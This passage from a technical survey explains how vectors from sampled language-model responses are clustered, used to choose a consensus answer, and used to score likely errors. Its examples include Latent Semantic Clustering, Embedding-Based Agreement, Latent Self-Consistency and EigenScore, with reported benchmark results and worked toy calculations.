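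K-means requires the number of groups in advance. With two groups, it places two centres, assigns each vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This finds the right groups in the toy example, but it would also split four agreeing samples into two groups and merge some of the answers if there were three distinct answers. The larger of two groups always holds at least half the samples, so its share can look like a majority even when the answers vary widely.

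Density-based methods group vectors in crowded regions and can leave isolated ones out. This can help identify odd samples, but it can also discard too much of the data. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) averaged the hidden states in each sentence of reasoning and clustered the resulting vectors with one such method, HDBSCAN, which labelled 77.1% of them as noise. The paper switched to k-means with twelve groups, which assigns every sentence to a group. With only eight samples per question, discarding three quarters of them would leave two to count.

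It is also possible to skip the grouping. Graph centrality treats each sample as a point in a network, connects every pair with a strength equal to their cosine, and adds up each point's connections. A simpler method averages all the vectors into a single centroid and ranks the samples by how close they are to it. If the vectors $u_i$ have length 1 and their average is $\bar u$, then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_i \cdot u_j = n\,(u_i \cdot \bar u).$$

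The left side is a sample's total connection strength, and the right side depends only on its cosine with the centroid. The two methods therefore rank the samples identically.

In the toy example, the centroid points at 31 degrees, where there is no sample, and the highest-ranked sample is the one at 15 degrees, the majority member closest to the minority. Grouping first would put the centre at 7.5 degrees and choose the sample at 5 or 10. In practice the difference may be small, since Ontalvilla and colleagues found that a single centroid selected answers almost as well as their clustering. They suggest that anisotropy may blur the groups together, or that the samples may not form sharply separate groups.

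### Grouping by entailment

Semantic entropy, the method of Kuhn and colleagues, groups texts rather than vectors. It puts two answers together only if a separate model judges that each implies (entails) the other. "1998" does not imply "1 October 1998", so the two answers about BSkyB went into separate groups. With eight samples, this takes up to 56 judgements, two for each pair.

An entailment judgement has a direct meaning, unlike a cosine similarity, and doesn't require a cut-off for closeness. However, the entailment model may miss what the context makes obvious. Lee and colleagues give the example of Shannon, who eats two cookies a night and wants to bake enough for 30 days. A model that breaks the problem into steps might ask how many cookies she eats "in one day" or "each night". The two questions are equivalent here, but the entailment model put them in separate groups when it saw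 them without the story. It still grouped them incorrectly when the story was included.

### Latent Semantic Clustering

Lee and colleagues propose to use the generating model's own hidden states instead, since the model has already read the story. Their method, Latent Semantic Clustering, works in four steps:

1. While the model generates $N$ samples, save one middle-layer vector per sample, taken at the last token.

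2. Put the cosine of every pair into an $N \times N$ matrix $A$.

3. Calculate $L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the row sums of $A$. Count how many eigenvalues of $L$ are below a threshold $\tau$, and call this number $k$.

4. Use the first $k$ eigenvectors as new coordinates for the samples, and sort them into $k$ groups with k-means.

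The third step relies on a theorem about graphs. If the entries of $A$ were 1 within groups and 0 between them, $L$ would have exactly one zero eigenvalue per group. Actual cosines fall between 0 and 1, so the method counts small eigenvalues instead of zeros.

For the original toy vectors, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.44 and four 1s, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly gives two groups. After adding the shared vector, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.99 and four 1s, and the same threshold gives one group. The published algorithm has no centring step. Lee and colleagues tune $\tau$ for each task on 100 validation examples, which can partly compensate for the lack of centring but means that the method uses some labelled data.

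In a test of the grouping itself, Llama3-8B proposed first steps for GSM8K problems, and a larger model, Llama3-70B, labelled which steps were equivalent. Precision is the share of a method's matches that agree with these labels, recall is the share of labelled matches that the method finds, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Seconds | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
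| Entailment, without the problem | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.130 | 1.5 GB |
| Entailment, with the problem | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.145 | 1.5 GB |
| Mistral-7B as a separate reader, with the problem | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 4.911 | 20 GB |
| Latent Semantic Clustering | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.007 | almost none |

The savings are real, but the accuracy results need careful interpretation. Mistral-7B did nearly as well when it read the problem alongside each step, so a large part of the advantage over entailment probably comes from using a capable language model that has seen the context, even if it didn't write the samples. The labels also came from another model, and the texts were short questions rather than complete solutions.

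The choice of clustering algorithm mattered less than the choice of vectors. On the same hidden states, Latent Semantic Clustering had an F1 of 0.879, a density-based method 0.868, and agglomerative clustering 0.866. K-means, with the number of groups chosen by a common rule of thumb, did worse at 0.739.

Lee and colleagues then used the groups to avoid exploring equivalent steps twice in a search over possible solutions. Compared with the same search using entailment, Latent Semantic Clustering needed no calls to the entailment model and between 1% (Llama on GSM8K) and 22% (Mistral on ARC, a set of science questions) fewer calls to the generating model. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point. Latent Semantic Clustering was also usually slightly better than entailment at flagging errors, although it did worse with Mistral on TriviaQA.

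### Vectors from other sources

The usual alternative to the generator's hidden states is an embedding model, a separate model for comparing texts, which Ontalvilla and colleagues mostly used. In the test on GSM8K steps, however, three embedding models had F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.73, and including the problem made each slightly worse. This reverses the ranking that Ontalvilla and colleagues found for complete answers, so the best source of representations may depend on whether the samples are fragments that need context or full responses that already contain it.

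Other vectors inside the generator may work better than hidden states. *LLM-based Embeddings* also tests averages of "value" vectors, which carry the information that tokens pass to one another. With Llama-2, these averages scored 52.3 on the 14 tasks, compared with 40.5 for averaged last-layer hidden states.

Another option is a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent a hidden state as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, only about 100 of more than 10,000 features were active at the chosen token. Two samples are close if the same few features are active in both, and those features often correspond to concepts people can recognise.

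Jiang and colleagues compared these sources on questions where twelve samples were split evenly, or seven to five, between two answers. They asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 which side's reasoning was more coherent. The side with the more similar autoencoder features matched its choice in 82% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Raw hidden states matched it in 45% to 73% of cases and entailment scores in 45% to 63%, while guessing would match it in 50%. Autoencoder features and raw hidden states still improved the accuracy of the chosen answers by similar amounts, so similarity between raw hidden states can apparently help select correct answers even when it doesn't reflect coherent reasoning.

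### What else makes vectors close

Length can bring averaged vectors together even when their content is unrelated. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, treat each token's vector as a shared vector $\mu$ plus independent noise. Averaging more tokens cancels more of the noise but leaves $\mu$ untouched. For texts of $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens, the expected cosine is roughly

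$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+r/n_1)(1+r/n_2)}},$$

where $r$ is the ratio of the squared size of the noise to that of $\mu$. With the values from one of their simulations, $r$ is about 41. Two averages over 10 tokens then have an expected cosine of 0.20, compared with 0.71 for 100 tokens and 0.96 for 1,000. A set of long, rambling samples could look like strong agreement for this reason alone.

The effect is also large in real models. Mitra and Kumar measured how close programs in other languages lay to their Python versions in four code models, and differences in length alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation. Using the last token doesn't always avoid the effect. In CLIP, a model that links text to images, length explained 21% of the variation in similarity for vectors taken at the end of the text, but less than 1% for averaged vectors.

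Format and wording matter because a hidden state starts out as a vector for the token, and each layer then adds information to it. If one response ends with a full stop and another with a closing bracket, their last-token hidden states start as different vectors, whatever the answers are. Right and wrong answers also change the hidden state in some of the same ways. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding an answer to a question moved the hidden state in a very consistent direction. But ranking candidate answers along that direction chose the right one only 26% to 35% of the time in three small models, which was worse than using the models' own probabilities.

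Vectors may also be close because the samples use the same method. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) clustered maths solutions by the size of the activations and gradients in each part of a model. Two language model judges found a shared approach in 77% to 82% of the clusters, but in only 6% to 11% of random sets of solutions. Asking for a different approach usually moved a solution to another cluster, while rephrasing the problem mostly did not.

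These clusters don't use the directions of hidden states, but if directions also group samples by approach, a wrong sample could end up with a correct one. In the bike trip problem, a sample that forgets the first stop calculates 45 and ends there, while a correct sample calculates 45 and then subtracts 20. Clustering could put these two together and leave the correct sample that subtracts both distances at once in a separate group.

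When Ontalvilla and colleagues embedded only the extracted final answers on MATH-500, the results came close to ordinary majority voting. Embedding the full responses gave consistently worse results, probably because differences in reasoning and wording separated samples that had reached the same answer. Using only the final answers avoids that problem, but the vectors then add little to what a careful parser could get by counting answers.

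## Choosing one answer by its position among the samples

When a parser cannot count matching answers, a program can still return the response closest to the others. Embedding-Based Agreement, a method from Ontalvilla and colleagues, clusters the responses and returns the one nearest the centroid of the largest cluster. It requires no labels or training.

### Results on maths, code and summaries

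Ontalvilla and colleagues drew 512 responses to each question from two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, at a temperature of 0.7. They applied their method to random subsets of up to 256 responses, repeating each selection 50 times to reduce noise. Unless stated otherwise, the vectors came from the embedding model Qwen-Embedding-8B.

The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 questions that Llama got right, depending on how one response was chosen.

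| Way of choosing | 4 samples | 16 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.8 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| Farthest from the overall centroid | 47.0 | 40.1 | 30.0 |
| Nearest the overall centroid | 57.5 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
| Embedding-Based Agreement | 57.6 | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| The same, with Llama's own hidden states | 56.2 | 60.5 | 62.1 |
| The same, with extracted answers only | 60.1 | 66.4 | 69.2 |
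| Majority vote | 58.2 | 67.3 | 71.9 |

Embedding-Based Agreement raised accuracy by 11 points, mostly from the first 16 samples. This is a large gain for a method that doesn't identify the final answer in each response, but majority voting on the same responses raised accuracy by 19 points. Comparing only the extracted answers, instead of whole responses, made up most of the difference.

With four samples, comparing extracted answers did better than voting. One likely reason is that votes among four samples often tie, and distances can break the tie. Another is that the same mathematical answer can be written in several ways, which can split the vote. Ontalvilla and colleagues distrusted string matching, so they had Qwen3 8B grade the answers after checking that the model agreed with human labels on 95.5% of 200 cases.

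Larger models improved as well. With 256 samples, Llama 70B rose from 70.0% to 78.8% on MATH-500, compared with 81.7% for a majority vote.

The gains were smaller on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems scored by running unit tests. Llama 8B rose from 66.0% to 70.1% and Qwen 8B from 83.5% to 88.1%. For this task, Ontalvilla and colleagues compared only the extracted code, so surrounding explanations could not affect the distances.

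On summaries of news articles, the gains were less than one point of ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 100 for word overlap with a reference summary. Llama 8B went from 29.2 to 30.0, and Qwen 32B did not improve. These results are hard to interpret because ROUGE can undervalue a good paraphrase.

Embeddings may not be necessary for gains of this size. *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) measures the similarity of two responses by the words, word pairs and word triples they share. The method repeatedly splits the samples into two groups and keeps the larger one until no clean split remains, then returns the response that overlaps most with the rest. With 16 samples from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.0% on MATH-500 and from 69.9% to 75.6% on HumanEval. These results aren't directly comparable with those for Embedding-Based Agreement because the models differ, but they make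 word overlap an obvious baseline for any method that uses hidden states.

### One centre or several clusters

Choosing the response nearest the overall centroid does almost as well as clustering for Llama 8B, but not for Qwen 8B. With 256 samples from Qwen 8B, clustering reached 89.9% accuracy. The response nearest the centroid reached 85.3%, barely better than a random response at 84.5%.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, argue on theoretical grounds that clustering the samples first is redundant because, with cosine similarity, choosing the response nearest the centroid is the same as minimum Bayes risk decoding. This older technique returns the candidate with the highest expected similarity to the model's other outputs.

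The argument is correct if the aim is to choose a response similar to all the samples, including those that give other answers. Clustering selects a response typical of the largest group, which is closer to what a vote does. The two aims can favour different responses, as in the previous section's toy example, and this may have happened with Qwen.

With 256 samples, choosing the response farthest from the centre gave accuracy about 23 points lower than choosing one at random for Llama, and 10 points lower for Qwen. The gap grew with the number of samples, as one would expect, because a larger set contains more extreme outliers. Distance from the centre is clearly related to quality, but part of the relationship may come from obviously broken responses, such as those that repeat themselves or stop early. Rejecting those is easier than choosing between two sensible solutions with different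 answers.

Replacing the embedding model with the generating model's own hidden state at the final token lowered accuracy on MATH-500 with 256 samples by 1.8 points for Llama 8B and 3.6 points for Qwen 8B. Qwen's accuracy with its own hidden states peaked at 87.5% with 64 samples and then fell to 86.2%. But on HumanEval, Llama 70B did better with its own hidden states (83.0%) than with the embedding model (80.6%). Hidden states are therefore a reasonable substitute that requires no separate embedding model, but it would be risky to assume that the loss in accuracy is always small.

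### Adding hidden states to a vote

Jiang and colleagues keep the parser and use hidden states to adjust the vote. Their method, Representation Consistency, first groups the samples by final answer. Each answer $a$ then gets the score

$$V_a = \lambda C_a + (1-\lambda)F_a,$$

where $F_a$ is the share of samples that give the answer and $C_a$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of hidden states in its group. The weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, the method is an ordinary majority vote.

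Suppose seven of twelve samples answer A, with an average similarity of 0.6, and five answer B, with an average similarity of 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.4$,

$$V_A = 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{7}{12} = 0.59, \qquad V_B = 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{5}{12} = 0.61.$$

B wins despite having fewer votes. With the same similarities but a nine-to-three split, A would have won by 0.69 to 0.51. At this weight, the hidden states mostly affect the result when the vote is close.

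An answer that only one sample gives has no pairs to average. Jiang and colleagues note that such an answer would always win at $\lambda = 1$, which implies that they treat its similarity as 1. It could also win too easily at lower weights. For Llama 3.1 8B with sparse autoencoder features, the best $\lambda$ averaged 0.73. At that weight, an answer given by one sample out of twelve scores 0.75, which beats an answer given by the other eleven if their average similarity is below 0.69.

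Jiang and colleagues tested four models on four multiple-choice datasets, with 6 or 12 responses per question. They scored only the questions on which the responses disagreed, since the method cannot change a unanimous answer. Majority voting got 45% to 53% of these right, depending on the model. Using raw hidden states raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points, and using autoencoder features raised it by 0.9 to 1.7.

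The gains are smaller across a whole test. Llama gained the most from raw hidden states, but its 1.8-point gain applies only to the roughly 45% of questions where its responses disagreed, so the gain over all questions is about 0.8 points. Some of that may come from breaking ties, which are common with six responses. The majority vote in this comparison broke ties by taking the last answer, which is no better than choosing arbitrarily.

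Representation Consistency also needs some labelled answers. Jiang and colleagues used the correct answers to half of the questions to choose $\lambda$ and the layer, then reported accuracy on the other half. The best $\lambda$ varied between models and datasets, so a value from one task may not suit another. The method did worse than voting in some individual tests, which they attribute to overfitting to the tuning half. Anyone with that many labelled answers could also train a verifier to recognise correct responses directly.

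The fairest comparison is with a baseline that had the same labels but replaced hidden-state similarity with a separate model's estimate of how strongly the responses in a group imply one another. This baseline gained 0.6 to 1.1 points over voting. Raw hidden states beat it by 0.8 points on Llama but by only 0.05 to 0.25 points on the three Gemma models, so most of the benefit on the Gemma models was available from the text alone.

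### Asking the model to choose

A model can also read all the responses and pick one. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put the responses into a single prompt and ask the model which is the most consistent with the others. This doesn't require a parser and can recognise partial agreement. In one of their examples, every response lists a different set of names, and the model picks the list whose names appear most often in the other lists.

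With eight samples, the method roughly matched voting on maths. PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% with voting and 85.7% with greedy decoding. The method also raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 62.1% to 67.7%.

On long government reports, the ROUGE-1 score rose from 38.8 to 40.2. Asking for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one raised it to 42.4, so consistency was evidently not the best criterion for that task, at least by ROUGE.

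The main weakness of Universal Self-Consistency is that its prompt grows with every sample. On GSM8K, accuracy fell when Chen, Aksitov and colleagues went from 8 samples to 16, which they suggest may be due to difficulty with long prompts and imperfect counting. On HumanEval, Ontalvilla and colleagues found that Universal Self-Consistency's score with Llama 8B fell from 70.0% with 8 samples to 67.5% with 128, while Embedding-Based Agreement's rose from 68.7% to 70.1%. On MATH-500, more than 16 responses did not fit into Llama's prompt. Universal Self-Consistency may therefore be the better choice only when there are few samples.

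### Using the model's confidence

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, score each response separately, without comparing it with the others. For a response of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ possible tokens, self-certainty is

$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\bigl(V\,p_{ij}\bigr),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. The score is zero if the model considers every token equally likely at every step, and it rises as the probability concentrates on a few tokens. The method returns the response with the highest score.

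Self-certainty did worse than majority voting when answers could be matched. On the MATH dataset, with 64 samples from Llama 3.1 8B, self-certainty scored 56.7% and majority voting scored 63.4%. Kang and colleagues therefore combined the two by ranking the $N$ responses by self-certainty and giving the response at rank $r$ a vote of weight $(N-r+1)^p$. This reached 64.1% with $p = 1.2$, but the best $p$ depends on the number of samples, and they recommend searching for it.

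Self-certainty can become less accurate with more samples, because one bad response is more likely to get an unusually high score. Ontalvilla and colleagues found that its accuracy on MATH-500 with Llama 8B peaked at 55.0% with 16 samples and fell to 51.7% with 256, slightly below choosing at random. Kang and colleagues saw steady improvement up to 64 samples on their own tests, so the problem doesn't appear everywhere. Choosing the most typical response is less vulnerable to it, since one strange response has little effect on where the others lie.

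### Learning vectors for comparing answers

Ordinary hidden states serve to predict the next token, so those of responses with the same answer won't necessarily be close together. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) train vectors that are close together when the answers match. They append six artificial "summary tokens" to each finished response and average the tokens' last-layer vectors. The model reuses its stored computations for the response, so it only has to process the six added tokens.

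Training changes only the input vectors for these six tokens, a total of 24,576 numbers for an 8-billion-parameter model. It moves responses with the same extracted answer closer together and those with different answers further apart. The answers come from a model's own responses, so training needs no answer key, but it needs questions whose answers a parser can extract.

To choose among $N$ responses with vectors $z_1, \dots, z_N$, Oh and Lee give each one the score

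$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\exp\left(\frac{\cos(z_i,z_j)}{0.5}\right)$$

and return the highest-scoring response. The exponential is supposed to reduce the influence of distant responses, but its effect can be small. Take the six toy vectors from the previous section, with four between 0 and 15 degrees and two at 80 and 85. The formula still selects the one at 15 degrees, the majority member closest to the minority.

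An optional extra step fixes this by finding the number of neighbours beyond which the average similarity drops most sharply, and ignoring any neighbours beyond it. In the toy example, the drop comes after three neighbours, and the choice moves to 5 or 10 degrees, in the middle of the majority.

The next table gives average accuracy on six short-answer tests with ten samples per question, without the optional step. The last two columns show how much time each method added to generating the samples.

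| Model | One sample | Majority vote | Universal Self-Consistency | Latent Self-Consistency | Added time, Universal | Added time, Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 72.2% | 67.7% | 72.3% | 7.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.0% | 77.1% | 75.4% | 76.8% | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4% | 82.7% | 82.5% | 82.6% | 9.7% | 0.9% |

On these tests, Latent Self-Consistency is as accurate as voting and adds almost no computation. It also works on longer outputs, but its advantage there is less certain. On HumanEval with Llama 8B, it scored 57.9%, against 56.9% for Universal Self-Consistency and 54.5% for a single sample. Scores varied by about two points between runs, and Oh and Lee say the differences between the methods on code are too small to rank them.

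The learned vectors seem to work largely by encoding the final answer. Oh and Lee used the model's output layer to turn the summary-token vectors into words. For one GSM8K solution ending in 72, two of the six positions gave "72" with nearly 100% probability. Measuring how close two such vectors are is therefore similar to checking whether their answers match, which explains why the method does about as well as a vote on short answers.

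Without this training, the results were much weaker. On MATH with Llama 8B, choosing an answer by the hidden state at the end-of-response token scored 43.9%, compared with 39.4% for a single sample, 52.5% for a vote and 52.6% for the summary tokens. An ordinary embedding model also scored 43.9%, which rose to 50.4% when Oh and Lee trained it the same way.

### When to use centrality and when to vote

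Selection by centrality is most useful when correct answers differ in wording. Suppose five samples say "Paris", four say "It's Paris" and seven say "London". An exact-match vote returns "London". Now let the two Paris answers have a cosine of 0.9 with each other and 0.2 with "London". The total similarity to all sixteen samples is

$$5 + 4 \times 0.9 + 7 \times 0.2 = 10.0$$

for "Paris" and $7 + 9 \times 0.2 = 8.8$ for "London", so the centroid method returns "Paris". This requires vectors that separate the cities well. If "London" had a cosine above 0.8 with both Paris answers, it would win again.

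Nguyen and colleagues built their method for this situation. It embeds the extracted answers and returns the one nearest the centroid. On SciQ, where short science answers can take several forms, it beat voting by about one point with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 65.8% and voting scored 52.8%. A single greedy response scored 65.0%, so most of the improvement over voting only recovered accuracy lost to random sampling.

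In their analysis, when the samples form two equally compact groups, the guarantee for the unweighted centroid holds only if more than half of the samples are in the correct group. Otherwise the method fails, as voting does. Choi and Li likewise warn that their method can reinforce an error that most samples share.

For numbers and multiple-choice letters, a vote with a careful parser is usually the better default, and it is simpler and doesn't need access to the model's weights. With many samples, Embedding-Based Agreement and self-certainty did worse than voting on maths, and Latent Self-Consistency matched it on short answers. The large gain that Nguyen and colleagues found on GSM8K is an exception, but a single greedy response did almost as well there. When different wording is the only obstacle to a vote, normalising the answers or grouping them by meaning may be enough.

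Programs can often be put to a vote too, by running them on the same inputs and counting matching outputs. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues tried this on BIRD-SQL, a set of database queries, and got 45.6%, compared with 45.5% when the model chose by reading the queries and 42.4% with greedy decoding. Reading the queries worked about as well as running them, which is encouraging for programs that are unsafe or too slow to run. Centrality is most clearly useful for such programs, and for explanations and summaries, which have no final answer to extract.

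## Detecting likely errors from the spread of the samples

Choosing the most central sample always gives an answer, even when the samples have almost nothing in common. Deciding whether to trust that answer requires a different score, which ranks questions by how likely the model is to be wrong. This score is usually a single number that measures how far apart the samples are. All the samples for a question share this number, so it can't help choose among them.

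Comparing questions also introduces differences that didn't matter before. For example, samples vary more on questions that allow many phrasings, whether or not the model knows the answer. A good score would measure only disagreement about the answer.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures disagreement in the text of the samples. Kuhn and colleagues group the samples by meaning and calculate the entropy from the share in each group. If five samples split three to two, the entropy is 0.67. If they split three, one and one, it is 0.95. The vote share is 0.6 in both cases because, unlike entropy, it doesn't depend on how the losing answers are split.

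Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, not systematic ones. A model that has learned a false fact tends to repeat it across samples, which keeps the entropy low.

Each cluster's share can come from counting its samples or from the probabilities that the model gave them. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues used probabilities, which can make the entropy misleadingly low for long responses. For example, if two solutions have log-probabilities of −40 and −50, the first gets over 99.99% of the weight, so the entropy is about 0.0005 even if they disagree. This may be one reason semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 on GSM8K in their tests. Another may be that two long solutions rarely imply each other in full, even when they reach the same answer.

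Grouping by meaning may not be necessary for short answers. Arana and colleagues found that semantic entropy did no better than the entropy of the extracted answers, but their semantic entropy also grouped answers by exact match, so the two scores could hardly differ. Their comparison between tasks is more informative. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.96 on instructions that a program could check, such as listing three colours in a given format, but only 0.68 on GSM8K and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions. These figures are rough because they used only 30 to 50 prompts of each kind.

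### How EigenScore works

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measured the spread of hidden states directly, without forming groups. Their EigenScore takes three steps:

1. Draw $K$ samples and take one vector from each. Chen and colleagues used the last token's hidden state in the middle layer.

2. Subtract from each vector the average of its own coordinates, then take the inner product of every pair. This gives a $K \times K$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

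3. Add a small number $\alpha$ to the diagonal and calculate

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$.

Without $\alpha$, the determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. Two vectors span a parallelogram, whose area is close to zero if they point in almost the same direction. Adding $\alpha$ keeps the logarithm finite when the volume is zero. A higher score means the samples are more spread out, which suggests that an error is more likely.

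Take two samples whose vectors have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, with $\alpha = 0.001$. The eigenvalues are $1.001 + \rho$ and $1.001 - \rho$. For closely matching samples with $\rho = 0.99$,

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 1.991 + \ln 0.011) = -1.91,$$

and for dissimilar samples with $\rho = 0.2$,

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 1.201 + \ln 0.801) = -0.02.$$

The subtraction in the second step doesn't remove a direction that all the samples share. Leaving it in matters less here than it does for a cut-off on cosine similarity, because a shared direction mostly enlarges one eigenvalue, and the others still reflect the differences between samples.

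Chen and colleagues justify the formula by noting that the entropy of a Gaussian distribution is half the log-determinant of its covariance, plus a constant. With ten samples in a space of thousands of dimensions, the formula is better treated as an analogy to entropy than as an estimate of it. It can still be interpreted as a volume without assuming a Gaussian distribution.

#### Nothing in the calculation refers to the truth

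As with the vote share, the true answer appears nowhere in these steps. Chen and colleagues print two cases that make this clear. Asked what people called the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor, LLaMA-7B answered "electors" in every sample, which is right. Asked which team had won the most Stanley Cups, it answered "the detroit red wings" in every sample, although the answer key has the Montreal Canadiens. Both questions scored −2.63. (The printed scores use base-10 logarithms, unlike the calculations above.)

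No threshold can separate two questions with the same score, which limits how well any measure of spread can detect errors. For example, if a model's samples are unanimous on 80% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, the score's AUROC cannot exceed 0.82, even if it ranks all the remaining questions perfectly.

#### Wording can count for more than disagreement

Very small eigenvalues have a large effect on the score because it averages logarithms. The table compares four sets of four samples, again with variance 1, $\alpha = 0.001$ and natural logarithms. Different answers have a correlation of 0, and different wordings of the same answer have a correlation of 0.9. The last column shows the entropy of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ when they are scaled to sum to 1 and treated as probabilities. Kernel language entropy, another measure of spread, uses a similar calculation.

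| Four samples | EigenScore | Entropy of the eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, word for word | −4.83 | 0 |
| Two answers, each twice, word for word | −3.11 | 0.69 |
| One answer in four wordings | −1.39 | 0.35 |
| Four different answers | 0.00 | 1.39 |

EigenScore gives a higher spread to four wordings of one answer than to an even split between two answers. The exact repeats in the split leave two eigenvalues at 0.001, which pull the average down. The entropy of the eigenvalues ranks the two cases correctly and doesn't need $\alpha$. A measure based on the convex hull, the smallest convex shape around all the points, depends only on the outermost samples, so a single odd response can make the spread look large even when the others agree closely.

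The real samples that Chen and colleagues print show a similar pattern. When the model was asked when the Catholic Church stopped saying Mass in Latin, it answered 1969 in nine of ten samples, in wordings that ranged from the bare year to a full sentence. The score was −1.59. When it was asked who said "have you no sense of decency", it answered Joseph Welch in five samples, Joseph McCarthy in four and "joe stalin" in one. The score was −1.85, which indicates less spread even though the answers differed far more.

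The threshold was −1.74, so the method flagged the answer to the first question and accepted the answer to the second. Both decisions counted as correct, because the answer key gives 1967 for the first and Welch for the second. But the first success looks accidental, since the samples mostly agreed on the wrong year. Comparing vectors helped more clearly on a question about whom the United States won independence from. The samples alternated between "britain", "england" and "great britain", and EigenScore accepted the answer while a measure of word overlap flagged it.

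The threshold itself came from labelled answers. Computing EigenScore doesn't require labels, but deciding how high a score is too high usually does.

### The original results

Chen and colleagues tested the score on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, with ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.5. The model answers from a passage of text in two of their four datasets, CoQA and SQuAD, and from memory in the other two, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to the reference answer. The table gives AUROC for LLaMA-7B.

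| Dataset | Perplexity | Lexical similarity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.641 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
| SQuAD | 0.575 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| Natural Questions | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.827 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the words of a single answer are under the model, so it requires no extra samples. Lexical similarity is the average overlap in wording between pairs of samples. It is the more useful comparison because it uses the same ten samples as EigenScore, but not their hidden states. EigenScore's largest lead over lexical similarity was 8.9 points, on SQuAD with OPT-6.7B.

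Perplexity outperformed EigenScore on TriviaQA for all three models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the short answers, which are mostly one or two words. Averaging over so few words loses little information, and the samples have little room to vary in wording.

Vectors from layers near the middle worked much better than those from the first or last layers, and the last token's vector worked better than an average over tokens. Performance improved with more samples, up to about 15, and dropped sharply at temperatures above 1.

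#### Feature clipping

The score misses errors that every sample repeats, so Chen and colleagues added a step called feature clipping to make such errors less uniform. They suspected that extreme activations in the second-to-last layer make a model overconfident. Feature clipping records this layer's activations for 3,000 tokens. For each position in the activation vector, it uses the recorded values to set limits that cut off the top and bottom 0.2%, then replaces any value beyond a limit with that limit.

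In tests with two models and two datasets, clipping raised the AUROC of EigenScore by 0.006 to 0.012 and that of lexical similarity by 0.009 to 0.018. Lexical similarity depends only on the text, so clipping must have changed the samples themselves. The main comparison used clipping for EigenScore but not for lexical similarity, which favoured EigenScore. When both use clipping, EigenScore's lead on CoQA with LLaMA-7B falls from 5.6 points to 3.8.

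These gains are averages over all errors, so they are weak evidence that clipping exposes the errors it should, those where every sample gives the same wrong answer. The evidence for that is mainly examples, such as a question on which LLaMA-7B had many extreme activations and kept naming Freddie Mercury as the singer of a Pink Floyd song.

### How the score performs on newer models

Li and colleagues tested EigenScore on 17 datasets covering question answering, maths, code, summaries and other tasks. The table gives the average AUROC for four of their 16 detectors and for SAPLMA, a probe they trained on labelled answers from each dataset.

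| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| EigenScore | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| SAPLMA (uses labels) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

EigenScore still beats semantic entropy but no longer beats lexical similarity, and perplexity does better than EigenScore on all four models. In a timing test on up to 100 examples per dataset, EigenScore took 434 seconds and perplexity took 4.5 seconds. Nearly all the difference came from generating five extra responses, since calculating EigenScore itself took less than 8 milliseconds per example.

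Li and colleagues tested a variant of the original method. They used the last layer and averaged over tokens, two choices that had done worse in the original experiments, and they drew five samples at a temperature of 1.0 instead of ten at 0.5.

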